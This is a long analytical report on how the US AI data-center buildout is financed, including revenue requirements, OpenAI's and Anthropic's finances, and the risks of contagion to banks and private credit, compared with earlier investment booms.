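Fuller disclosure would be faster, since the SEC can require it without waiting for a new accounting standard. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh asked for more detail on renewal options and residual value guarantees. In October he suggested that companies explain these obligations more fully than in a few footnotes. For Hyperion, a useful table would list each date when Meta can leave, the guaranteed minimum on that date and the debt still outstanding. Investors could then judge the probabilities themselves.

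Policy may instead be moving toward looser rules. SEC staff relaxed a safeguard for data center securitization in August, and Jones was also preparing for companies to be allowed to report twice a year instead of four times. If Meta's leases that have not yet started kept growing by 27.5 percent a quarter, they would grow by 63 percent between half-yearly reports.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Myers West asked Congress and financial regulators to oversee complex AI financing more closely before a crisis occurs. She co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The hearing gives the committee a reason to ask regulators what they know, but it does not require any company to disclose more.

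Van Nieuwerburgh's most ambitious proposal is for the Fed, the Treasury and other regulators to map each large project. The map would show who owns the assets, who owes the debt, who signed the lease, who guarantees the construction and the resale value, and who loses money if demand disappoints. He wants investors to price the risks correctly and regulators to see them early, but he does not want to stop the investment.

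Readers can already answer most of these questions about Hyperion from public reports, so the map would be more useful for combining information on many projects. It could show, for example, that 20 apparently separate loans all depend on Meta, or that one insurer holds debt from ten projects through different funds. Accounting reform can't show this, because each company reports only on itself.

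The Fed has started to examine how AI is financed. Gomes complained in August that it needed better data on who finances AI and where the leverage is. In November its Financial Stability Report included its first section on data center leverage, with the $3 trillion count and estimates of banks' exposure. Fed chair Kevin Warsh also said that staff had begun to model several scenarios for AI, including one in which it disappoints.

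These totals cover groups of companies and lenders, so they don't show which investors would lose money if a particular project failed. The Fed acknowledges that private credit deals make even the total amount of AI debt hard to measure. Identifying who bears the risk of each project would require loan-by-loan information from private funds and insurers, but in the United States oversight is split between the states, which regulate insurers, and the SEC, which oversees most fund managers.

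## Whether AI revenue can pay for the investment

Who holds the debt matters much less if the data centers earn enough to repay it. In September Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the data centers would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year to give investors a 10 percent return. Brown puts that revenue at roughly 9 percent of GDP and reports that it would have to arrive within six years.

EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes the target as what the data centers must earn each year once fully running, not a forecast of sales in 2032. The 10 percent is a return on the whole investment, before lenders and shareholders divide it, so cheaper borrowing would not lower the target. An October update cut the target to $3.55 trillion, although it raised the capacity in operation by 2032 from 183 to 188 GW.

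The comparison with U.S. GDP makes the target look slightly harder to reach than it is, because American data centers also serve customers abroad. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so 9 percent of its GDP is a little over 2 percent of world output.

### Rebuilding the estimate

An investor who buys an asset has to recover its cost, plus a return, before it wears out. With equal yearly payments, the cash needed is:

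**yearly cash = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here r is the required return and n is the asset's life in years. At 10 percent, $100 of chips that last six years must bring in $23 a year, and $100 of buildings that last 20 years must bring in $12.

The October update assumes that computing equipment lasts six years and that half of all revenue is left after running costs. Total investment is nearly $9 trillion. Splitting $9 trillion in the same proportions as the model campus, and assuming that buildings and power connections last 20 years, gives:

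| | Cost ($ trillion) | Life (years) | Cash needed per year ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 6.1 | 6 | 1.41 |
| Buildings and power | 2.9 | 20 | 0.34 |
| Total | 9.0 | | 1.75 |

If half of revenue goes on running costs, generating $1.75 trillion of cash requires $3.5 trillion of revenue, which is within 2 percent of the published figure. Chips account for four-fifths of that cash but only two-thirds of the investment cost, because investors have little time to earn back the money spent on them.

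The same method gives about $3.3 trillion for the September version, a tenth less than Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. Valuing all 183 GW at 2032 prices would give $3.8 trillion. He may therefore have used higher prices in September, which would explain why the target fell while capacity rose.

At the $3.55 trillion revenue target, each gigawatt earns $18.9 billion a year and is assumed to cost $9.4 billion to run. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost only about $0.7 billion. The other $8.7 billion is far more than it takes to guard and repair a building, so it must also cover the salaries, research and marketing of the companies that turn computing into products. The target is therefore best read as what the final customers of AI have to pay, not as the rent on the data centers.

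If running costs took two-thirds of revenue instead of half, the target would rise to $5.38 trillion. The required return matters less. Lowering it to 7 percent reduces the rebuilt figure from $3.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion, and the figure would still be $2.3 trillion if investors wanted only their money back.

### If chips last three, five or eight years

Changing only the life of the equipment gives these targets:

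| Equipment life | Rebuilt estimate ($ trillion a year) | October update ($ trillion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 5 years | 3.9 | – |
| 6 years | 3.5 | 3.55 |
| 8 years | 3.0 | – |

The errors are lopsided. Two extra years of life save about $0.5 trillion a year, while three fewer years cost more than $2 trillion.

A chip's "life" here means the time during which it earns enough to be worth running, which can end long before the chip breaks. Oracle's four-year-old chips were renting for more in the autumn of 2026 than they had before, which supports the longer estimates of chip life. But competition from newer chips can reduce an old chip's earnings well before its sixth year.

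Late customers cause a similar problem. If revenue arrives two years after the investment, a six-year chip has only four years left to earn back its cost, and must bring in 66 percent more in each of them than if revenue had started immediately. A 20-year building has 18 years left and must bring in only 26 percent more per year. A data center full of GPUs therefore can't go without customers for as long as railroads could.

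### The trillion-dollar gap

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found in September that six companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than they had earned from it, as Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. The six are Van Nieuwerburgh's five hyperscalers and SpaceX. Bernstein and Cummings's argument is mainly about timing. They assume that chips lose their value after about five years, and they expect investors to run out of patience before the revenue arrives.

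The gap alone is weak evidence of a bad investment. If Harbor Cloud spends $100 million on a data center that will earn $40 million a year, it has a gap of $60 million after the first year, even if the project turns out well. A company that doubles its spending every year will always have a large gap, because most of its assets are new.

In another way, the gap is too small, because it is spending minus revenue, and some of that revenue pays for electricity and staff and can't repay the investment. Revenue can also be counted twice. If a law firm pays an AI lab $100 and the lab pays $60 of it to a hyperscaler, the two companies report a total of $160 in AI revenue, although only $100 came from a customer. And if the lab pays the hyperscaler with money from the lab's shareholders, the hyperscaler reports AI revenue that didn't come from users of AI.

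Bernstein and Cummings's estimate of future revenue is more useful. By Peck's account, AI revenue has to triple or quadruple in 2027 and keep doing so annually for ten years. This presumably means that revenue must reach three or four times its present level in 2027 and stay there, since ten triplings in a row would multiply it by 59,000.

Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions lead to a similar answer. They imply that every dollar invested needs about 39 cents of revenue a year, so $1 trillion needs $390 billion. That is 3.6 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year. The match is partly luck, because the labs' revenue is not the same as the hyperscalers' revenue from AI, but it suggests that the two estimates differ mainly in what they cover. Bernstein and Cummings estimate the revenue needed to pay for the data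 centers that companies have already bought, while Van Nieuwerburgh includes everything due by 2032, which is about nine times as much.

According to Peck, Goldman Sachs also found in September that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was below what they need to break even on their capex. Goldman is more confident than Bernstein and Cummings that the companies will eventually earn a return. Requiring them only to break even, rather than earn 10 percent, lowers the target in the rebuilt estimate by a third.

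Goldman Sachs separately projects $765 billion of AI capex in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year. This forecast doesn't help decide who is right, because Goldman derives it from analysts' expectations of Nvidia's chip sales and says it is not forecasting demand for AI.

Cummings and Goldman both expect AI to pay off eventually, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Cummings told Peck that trillions of dollars of profit are probably available, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline." Bernstein and Cummings also assume that the cost of capital will not rise much. This assumption is more optimistic than their conclusion, and it now looks generous because interest rates have been rising.

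### OpenAI's revenue and losses

The two largest AI labs matter here because their demand supports much of the construction, and their accounts are the best available evidence of what customers will pay.

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter, with demand picking up for newer models and business products. It was about 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The losses come from figures that OpenAI gave investors and The Wall Street Journal reported, as relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding them to revenue gives OpenAI's costs:

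| OpenAI, 2026 | Second quarter ($ billion) | Third quarter ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | +3.3 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 | +0.8 |
| Costs | 16.8 | 20.9 | +4.1 |

OpenAI lost $1.51 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. This clearly improved, but each additional dollar of revenue still came with $1.24 of additional costs. If that continued, OpenAI would never break even, however much it grew, so it would have to slow its spending. If costs stayed at their third-quarter level, revenue would have to roughly double to cover them.

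The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which brings OpenAI's loss for the quarter to $13.5 billion. Both figures differ from the cash that left the company, because pay in shares uses no cash, while a prepayment for computing can use cash long before the company records it as a cost. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability."

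OpenAI's annualized revenue, the latest monthly figure multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion in the autumn, $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before. Landymore (2026) says in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the difference as an admission of weakness. According to Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, while OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of these sales.

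Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, so its revenue is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. If counting the same way added 40 percent to OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, the total would be $14 billion instead of $10 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion.

### Anthropic's revenue and computing bills

Anthropic had $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly twice that, according to a Reuters report on its prospectus that Peck cites. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to the prospectus figure in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. More than half of this came in the third quarter.

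Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. The number of these customers grew more than twelvefold in a year, similar to revenue's growth, so the growth doesn't depend on a handful of very large accounts. A few customers could still make up a large share of revenue.

Growth has slowed recently. Peck reports that annualized revenue had passed $65 billion in the second quarter, and the third quarter's $17 billion is equivalent to only slightly more, at $68 billion a year. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also says that Anthropic's growth has slowed while OpenAI has regained momentum.

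Anthropic would need that growth to pay for its known computing deals. Repaying the $34.5 billion of debt in its June chip lease over five years at 6 percent interest would cost about $8 billion a year. October's $63 billion deal would cost $15 billion a year on the same terms. Together, these payments would equal about a third of Anthropic's current revenue, before the cost of buildings and electricity.

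Amazon also has contracts to supply Anthropic with 5 GW of its Trainium chips and OpenAI with 2 GW. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates, the owner of a gigawatt needs about $8 billion a year to earn 10 percent, so Anthropic's 5 GW would cost another $40 billion a year plus running costs, though Amazon's chips may be cheaper than the Nvidia racks in his model. If all these deals were running today, they would take roughly $63 billion of Anthropic's $68 billion in revenue. The deals will start in stages, and Anthropic can afford them only if its revenue keeps rising as they start.

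### Will the labs run out of cash in 2027?

The abstract and introduction of Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft describe a cash shortfall for the hyperscalers in 2026. They do not forecast one for both labs in 2027, so that claim should not be credited to him on that evidence. It needs support from the labs' own finances, which have looked very different since November.

Anthropic sold new shares worth $91.6 billion in its initial public offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The two sales raised $117.6 billion before fees, on top of the $65 billion raised in May.

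To spend the November money by the end of 2027, Anthropic would have to spend about $9 billion a month more than it takes in, which is roughly its loss for all of 2025. This could happen if Anthropic bought its own data centers, or if most of its computing capacity arrived at once and revenue stopped growing. Neither looks likely enough to make a 2027 shortfall the main expectation, especially since the company has told investors it will have profitable quarters.

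The claim is more plausible for OpenAI. If its adjusted loss keeps growing by $0.8 billion a quarter, its adjusted losses will total $66.5 billion from October 2026 through the end of 2027. OpenAI will need about that much from its reserves and investors if its cash use is close to its losses.

But OpenAI may be able to raise the money it needs by selling shares. It is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times, and has put off its stock market listing until 2027. At that valuation, selling new shares equal to about 5 percent of the company would raise $62.5 billion, nearly the whole projected loss. OpenAI would run short only if investors would not buy at close to this price and the company did not cut its spending.

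A lab's computing might continue even if the lab ran out of money. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that the dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a railroad-style bust. A hyperscaler that bought a failing lab might keep its customers and data centers, which would hurt competition but benefit the data centers' landlords.

### What new share capital changes

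The $117.6 billion is equity, so Anthropic never has to repay it, and it would cover about five years of payments on the June and October chip leases. Landlords and lenders who depend on Anthropic are therefore safer than they were in October, but they will lose that protection if Anthropic spends the money on losses.

The sale does not help meet the $3.7 trillion test, which depends on what customers pay. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $117.6 billion would buy less than 3 GW of the 188 GW in the October update.

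Some of the money Anthropic raised may return to the companies that invested it. More than a fifth came from companies that make chips or sell computing power, and Anthropic will spend a good deal of it on both. When Google buys $1 billion of shares and Anthropic uses the money to rent Google's computers, Google reports $1 billion of revenue without anyone having paid for AI. Google does own the shares, which may turn out to be worth more than they cost, but the revenue doesn't show that data centers can pay for themselves.

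This objection is weaker than it was when labs raised most of their money privately, because the public buyers supplied almost four-fifths of the new capital and most of them do not sell computers.

### The case for optimism

The two labs' combined revenue is growing much faster than the test requires. It grew about fivefold over the past year, and would have to grow about 80 percent a year for six years to reach $3.55 trillion by itself. If other AI companies supplied half of that total, 60 percent a year would be enough.

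Few companies keep up such rates once they are large, but fast early growth could lower the rate needed later. If revenue tripled in the first year and doubled in the second, it would need to grow only 53 percent a year after that.

Data centers are also full, and customers pay high prices to use them. Even CoreWeave's long contracts, which are cheaper, bring in $20–25 million per megawatt a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's target works out to $18.9 million per megawatt, or $22.7 million counting only the power that reaches the computers. Today's rents would therefore roughly meet the target, even though it has to cover the labs' costs as well as the landlords'.

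The current shortage does not settle whether AI revenue can pay for the investment, for two reasons. First, the United States has only about 50 GW of data centers today, and the target assumes 188 GW more. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens." Second, the labs pay some of their rent with shareholders' money. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter. If labs could spend only what customers pay them, they would rent fewer computers and rents would probably be lower.

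Better models are the main reason to think demand could grow enough to pay for the investment. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for customers. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in one quarter and now make up about half of its revenue.

Business customers have to supply most of the money. The asset manager PIMCO calculated that 4.9 billion people paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. Reaching $3.55 trillion at that price would take 14.8 billion subscribers, and the world has about 8 billion people. Chatbot subscriptions therefore can't meet the target unless they become much more expensive. Agents that do paid work could meet it, because a company that would spend $80,000 a year on a task has reason to pay an AI lab $20,000 for it.

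Greater efficiency also helps pay for the investment. Anthropic lists a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among its third-quarter results. With four times the output from each chip, a lab could halve its prices and still double its revenue per chip, if demand rose enough to use the extra output. Competition may force even larger price cuts. OpenAI's recovery came with what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts, which benefit customers but reduce the revenue from each unit of computing.

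Wachter and Wachter infer from current spending what investors must believe. Their model implies that current investment makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7 times and AI grows to between 8 and 39 percent of the economy. Van Nieuwerburgh's 9 percent is near the bottom of that range, which makes his target look less extreme. But the range can't show that investors are right, because the model derives it from their spending.

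The growth so far is evidence that customers value AI, and it makes a complete collapse of demand hard to imagine. It is much weaker evidence that revenue will reach $3.55 trillion a year, which is 33 times the two labs' current revenue. Even if the data centers brought in $2.3 trillion a year at the same margin, investors would only recover their money, with no return. If debt had financed much of the investment, the interest would leave shareholders with a loss.

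### The autumn fall in AI shares

Stock investors became more doubtful in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

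The fall in tech stocks may reflect more than doubts about AI revenue. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), lists three worries among investors: returns on AI spending, financing, and the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The Milwaukee Sun mentions the fear that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for some data center developers.

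These worries affect revenue differently. If politicians block new data centers, chip makers sell fewer chips, but existing data centers become scarcer and their owners can charge more. Higher interest rates can lower share prices even if nobody changes their forecast of AI revenue. For example, a company that will pay its shareholders $100 million next year and 5 percent more every year after that is worth $2.5 billion if investors want a 9 percent return, but $2.2 billion if they want 9.5 percent. That is a fall of 11 percent, about as much as the Nasdaq lost.

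In January, Aldasoro and colleagues pointed out that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied about AI companies, and that the boom depended on these companies meeting high earnings expectations. Some of the autumn's fall in share prices may only have narrowed the gap between the two markets.

Investors did not give up on AI after the Nasdaq's worst day. Two weeks later, in November, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price reflects how much revenue investors still expect, but they were wrong about the whole market in October and could be just as wrong about Anthropic.

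The fall does make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. A company whose share price has dropped 12 percent must sell 14 percent more shares to raise the same amount. This matters little to Microsoft, which still funds its investment from its own cash flow, but a great deal to OpenAI, which has not yet gone public and may need tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027.

Rental prices for AI chips will be a better test of AI demand than share prices. If customers keep renewing contracts for old chips at higher prices while many gigawatts of new data centers open, the revenue target will look more realistic. If rental prices fall sharply as soon as supply catches up, lenders will learn how many of their tenants could pay only because scarce computing kept prices high.

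## How losses could spread through the financial system

How much has to go wrong before lenders lose money depends on two cushions in each project. Take a project company with a $100 million data center and $90 million of debt. Its owners have $10 million of equity, so a 10 percent fall in the data center's value wipes them out, and lenders are exposed to any further fall. If the project earns $9.2 million a year after costs and owes $8 million in debt payments, its debt coverage is 1.15, the same as Hyperion's. Its income can then fall by 13 percent before it has too little cash to pay:

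**tolerable fall in value = 1 − debt ÷ value = 1 − 90 ÷ 100 = 10%**

**tolerable fall in income = 1 − 1 ÷ coverage = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.15 = 13%**

A project can fail one of these tests and pass the other. The table assumes that the income continues indefinitely and that buyers value the data center by the yearly return they want on it, at first 9.2 percent:

| | Income ($ million) | Value ($ million) | Owners' equity ($ million) | Coverage |
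|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.2 | 100 | 10 | 1.15 |
| Buyers want a return of 10.5% | 9.2 | 88 | −2 | 1.15 |
| Income falls 15% for one year | 7.8 | 99 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Income falls 10% permanently | 8.3 | 90 | 0 | 1.04 |

In the second row, the owners' equity is worth nothing on paper, but the project still makes every loan payment. The loss may stay hidden until the owners sell or the loan falls due. In the third row, the project is $0.2 million short for a year, but the building is worth more than the debt, so the owners would do well to cover the shortfall. 许 writes that a 10 percent fall in a project's cash flow could wipe out its equity. The last row shows that this is true if the fall is permanent, though lenders still get every payment.

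A strong tenant changes both tests. While its lease lasts, the rent stays the same whatever happens to the rental market, so income falls only if the tenant can't pay or has a right to stop. A residual value guarantee protects the lenders in a similar way when the tenant leaves. If the data center then sells for $60 million, with the full $90 million still owed, the $40 million loss breaks down like this:

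| | Owners lose ($ million) | Tenant pays ($ million) | Lenders lose ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Guarantee from a healthy tenant | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Guarantee from a bankrupt tenant that pays 40% of what it owes | 10 | 12 | 18 |

The guarantee does nothing for the owners, who lose their $10 million in every row.

### Four sources of loss

In the abstract of the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh names four risks to investors:

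| Risk | Who usually loses first | Who loses next | Effect of a fall in AI demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tenants | Landlords, when leases end | Lenders to the building | Worse |
| Obsolete equipment | Owners of the chips | Lenders secured on the chips, then landlords | Worse |
| Late power or chips | Developers, or a tenant that owes rent anyway | Construction lenders | Usually milder, because fewer builders compete for supplies |
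| Low resale value | Owners | Guarantors, then lenders | Worse |

A landlord with a single tenant has no other income if the tenant leaves. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh added that a hyperscaler that needs less computing power may move its work out of rented data centers and into its own. For example, a hyperscaler that owns 7 GW and rents 3 GW could respond to a 20 percent drop in its needs by giving up 2 of the 3 rented gigawatts, and its landlords would lose two-thirds of their business.

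The hyperscaler would have good reason to do this, since it has already paid for its own buildings and can save the rent on the others. But it saves the rent only once the leases end, and if the rented sites are newer, it might close its own oldest ones instead. Van Nieuwerburgh gave no data on how tenants behaved in past downturns, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

When equipment becomes obsolete, the first losses fall mostly on hyperscalers' shareholders, because hyperscalers own most of the chips. Buildings can become obsolete too. A rack of ordinary processors often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well over 100, and many older data centers can't support that load without extensive refitting. Another such increase could make the buildings now under construction obsolete. A $90 million loan at Hyperion's interest rate of 6.58 percent, repaid in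 equal yearly payments over 20 years, still has about $50 million outstanding after 12. If the building is useful for only those 12 years, lenders need a guarantee to cover that balance, or land and a grid connection worth as much.

Obsolescence can also cause losses while demand is strong. A much better chip hurts the owners of old chips but lowers the AI labs' costs, which makes the labs safer tenants.

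In most projects, the developer bears the cost of delays first. On an $80 million construction loan at 8 percent, each year of delay adds $6.4 million in interest, almost a third of a developer's $20 million equity. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in March that lenders who rely on rent could also face a shortfall if missing chips leave a campus with less computing power than assumed in its contracts. However, widespread delays make finished data centers more valuable, so a lender with both finished and unfinished projects is partly hedged.

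The resale value of GPUs depends on all the other risks, and in a slump the likely buyers need less computing power too. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that smaller companies pledge as collateral, and they also buy shares in some of these companies, according to 第一财经's summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. In a slump, those shares would lose value just as the guarantees came due.

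The same losses are much more dangerous to a lender when they happen at once than when they are spread out. A lender might have ten equal loans, each to a different project and each with a 5 percent chance of default. If the projects fail independently, the chance that three or more loans default is about 1 percent. If all ten projects depend on one tenant and fail only when it does, the chance that all ten loans default is 5 percent, even though the average loss is the same.

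### What the shares of data center landlords suggest

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh used share prices to test whether data centers have come to share the stock market's risks. A stock's *beta* measures how far it tends to move with the market. He found that the beta of listed data center REITs rose from roughly 0.5 to around 1, which means that when the market falls 10 percent, their shares tend to fall about 10 percent instead of about 5.

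He used monthly returns from January 2018 to December 2025. For each 36-month window, he estimated how the REITs' returns over Treasury bills varied with those of the S&P 500. He controlled for the return on ten-year Treasury bonds and for four standard patterns in share returns, such as the difference between small and large companies. The Treasury control matters because property shares often react to interest rates.

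In a second version, Van Nieuwerburgh split the S&P 500 into AI stocks and the rest. Over the last three years of the sample, data center REITs moved as closely with the non-AI stocks as with the AI ones. He concluded that data centers are a weaker hedge for AI-related risk than investors might hope.

A higher beta matters most for projects with a lot of debt. Suppose the market falls 20 percent and a landlord's shares fall by as much. If debt finances a quarter of the landlord's assets, the fall implies a 15 percent loss in the value of its properties. The same loss at a project with 90 percent debt would wipe out the owners' equity and leave the lenders with losses too.

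But the estimate is imprecise. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates seven numbers from the 36 observations in each window. If the REITs' own monthly swings are about as large as the market's, the standard error of each beta is about 0.2. The rise from 0.5 to 1 is then about twice the standard error of the difference between two separate windows, so it is probably real but could be much smaller. A smooth rise on a chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight years contain only two full windows that don't overlap.

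The sample also differs from the projects that worry him. Very few data center REITs are listed, and the two largest, Equinix and Digital Realty, rent space to many customers. Neither resembles a project company with one tenant and 90 percent debt. He also defined AI stocks by an AI fund's holdings in March 2026, so the group may include companies that investors didn't think of as AI stocks in 2018.

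A beta of 1 is also the market average. Beta measures *systematic* risk, which investors can't escape by holding many different stocks. This differs from systemic risk, since a supermarket chain could have a beta of 1 without threatening any bank. Van Nieuwerburgh's result therefore supports the claim that a stock market crash would hurt data center owners, but it is weak evidence that data centers could cause a banking crisis.

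### Would a crash look like 2001 or 2008?

Banks could survive the losses, as in 2001, or fail, as in 2008. The outcome depends mostly on how soon lenders need their money back, how much the banks have lent and how much everyone has borrowed.

| | 2001 | 2008 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money behind the investments | Mostly shares and long-term bonds | Much short-term borrowing behind long-term mortgages | Mostly long-term, but shorter for construction and chips |
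| Banks' exposure | Limited | Very large | Close to $1 trillion at the largest US banks, broadly counted |
| Leverage | High at many telecom companies | High at banks and their off-balance-sheet vehicles | Low at most hyperscalers, about 90% at Hyperion |

On the Brookings podcast, Aaron Klein compared AI's project companies with the *structured investment vehicles* of the mid-2000s. These vehicles bought long-term mortgage debt with money they had borrowed for a few months or less. They had to find new lenders each time their loans came due, and if they couldn't, they had to sell their assets at whatever price they could get. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that projects like Hyperion match long-term debt with long-lived assets. Beignet's bondholders can't demand their money back before it is due.

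This is the best reason to expect something closer to 2001, though it has exceptions. Construction loans need refinancing after a few years, and the developer in New Mexico may face this problem. Some AI projects also have long-term debt but a tenant on a short lease, so their income may end before the debt is repaid. This is the opposite of the problem the vehicles of 2008 had.

Investors in private credit also can't withdraw their money as fast as bank depositors can. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that most of the funds lock up institutional investors' money for about four to eight years. Business development companies, which also take money from individuals, have been limiting withdrawals, and by November investors were taking out more than they put in, according to 第一财经. Limits on withdrawals protect a fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but they don't give it new money to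 lend, so a developer could still be unable to refinance.

Large banks have nearly $1 trillion in AI exposure, according to a Fed count reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The count includes exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, project companies, private credit vehicles and utilities. It is higher than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $700–800 billion, but it also covers a wider group of borrowers, some of them very safe. Lending to Microsoft, for example, is much less risky than lending to an unfinished campus in New Mexico.

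How much a bank could lose depends on how concentrated its lending is in AI. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity would have a bad year if it lost 30 percent on $5 billion of AI loans, since the $1.5 billion loss would equal 15 percent of its equity. If it had $20 billion of AI loans, the same loss rate would cost it $6 billion, or 60 percent of its equity, and it might need rescuing.

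A bank that lends through a private credit fund is better protected, because the fund's investors take the first losses. But the bank may fear losses and cut the fund's credit line long before any reach it. The fund then stops refinancing developers, and some of them default even though their buildings are full. That would be a smaller version of the 2008 credit crunch, and it could start without large losses at any bank.

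A crash could also damage the economy without hurting banks, as the 2001 crash did. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School in the spring that without data centers, "We'd basically be in a recession right now." In the March draft, he credited AI infrastructure with essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated that it added much less, an average of 0.4 percentage points a year over about three years, and even that may be too high because some of the equipment is imported. Based on Goldman Sachs' August forecast, AI investment equals about 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026. If that investment fell by half, the direct loss would be up to 0.9 percent of GDP, less any savings on imported chips.

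A fall in AI companies' share prices could reduce consumer spending. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, cites an estimate attributed to Goldman Sachs that AI-related companies gained roughly $19 trillion in market value between ChatGPT's release and late 2025. Losing half of that gain would make shareholders $9.5 trillion poorer. If they spent 3 cents less a year for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $285 billion a year, or almost 1 percent of GDP.

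Economist Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also worries about both effects. He thinks the stock market looks like a bubble but expects a bust to be milder than 2008, because the loss of wealth would be smaller and affect spending less, and the financing is less fragile. He finds the financing much harder to assess, so he is least sure about that part.

### What followed earlier booms

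In September 1873, the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after putting too much money into the Northern Pacific Railway, whose bonds it could not sell fast enough. A panic followed, other banks failed, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. After another panic in 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership. In most cases, though, the trains kept running under new owners or with less debt.

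Cooke's bank failed because it had put money that depositors could withdraw at any time into a railroad that would take years to finish. A bank today with many construction loans it can't sell would be in a similar position, although it would have insured deposits and far more capital.

Banks fared better in the telecom bust. Companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed, and in 2002 WorldCom filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lost both sales and money they had lent customers to buy their products. Chip makers that guarantee their customers' debt are taking a similar risk. Unlike AI chips, the unused fiber could sit idle for years and still be useful when internet traffic caught up.

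Aldasoro and colleagues compared six earlier investment booms, including oil and mining booms and Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s. On average, GDP growth was more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom ended than during the boom. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although it was one of the smaller booms relative to GDP. The size of a boom is therefore a poor predictor of the slowdown that follows. But six cases are very few, and other events, such as the September 2001 attacks, also slowed some of these economies.

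### Official assessments and the case for moderate risk

In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and to financial stability to be "moderate", partly because of the size of the investment. By their count, spending on data centers and chip factories was about 1 percent of US GDP in mid-2025, half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. They expected spending on data centers alone to reach between 0.8 and 1.3 percent of GDP within five years. Goldman's figure for 2026 is already well above that range, which makes the comparison with the dot-com boom much less reassuring than it was in January, although the figure may include more kinds of investment.

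Their second reason was that private credit funds had lent little to AI companies. Only about 20 percent of the funds had made any such loans, and AI loans were about 5 percent of the average fund's lending. If a fund has borrowed half the money it lends, and it loses 40 percent on AI loans that make up 5 percent of its lending, its investors lose 4 percent of their money.

The average may understate how exposed some funds are. If it includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about 25 percent of their money in those loans, and the same 40 percent loss would cost their investors 20 percent. The data may also miss many project companies, because they identify borrowers by categories such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Cloud Tech" rather than by who uses the building.

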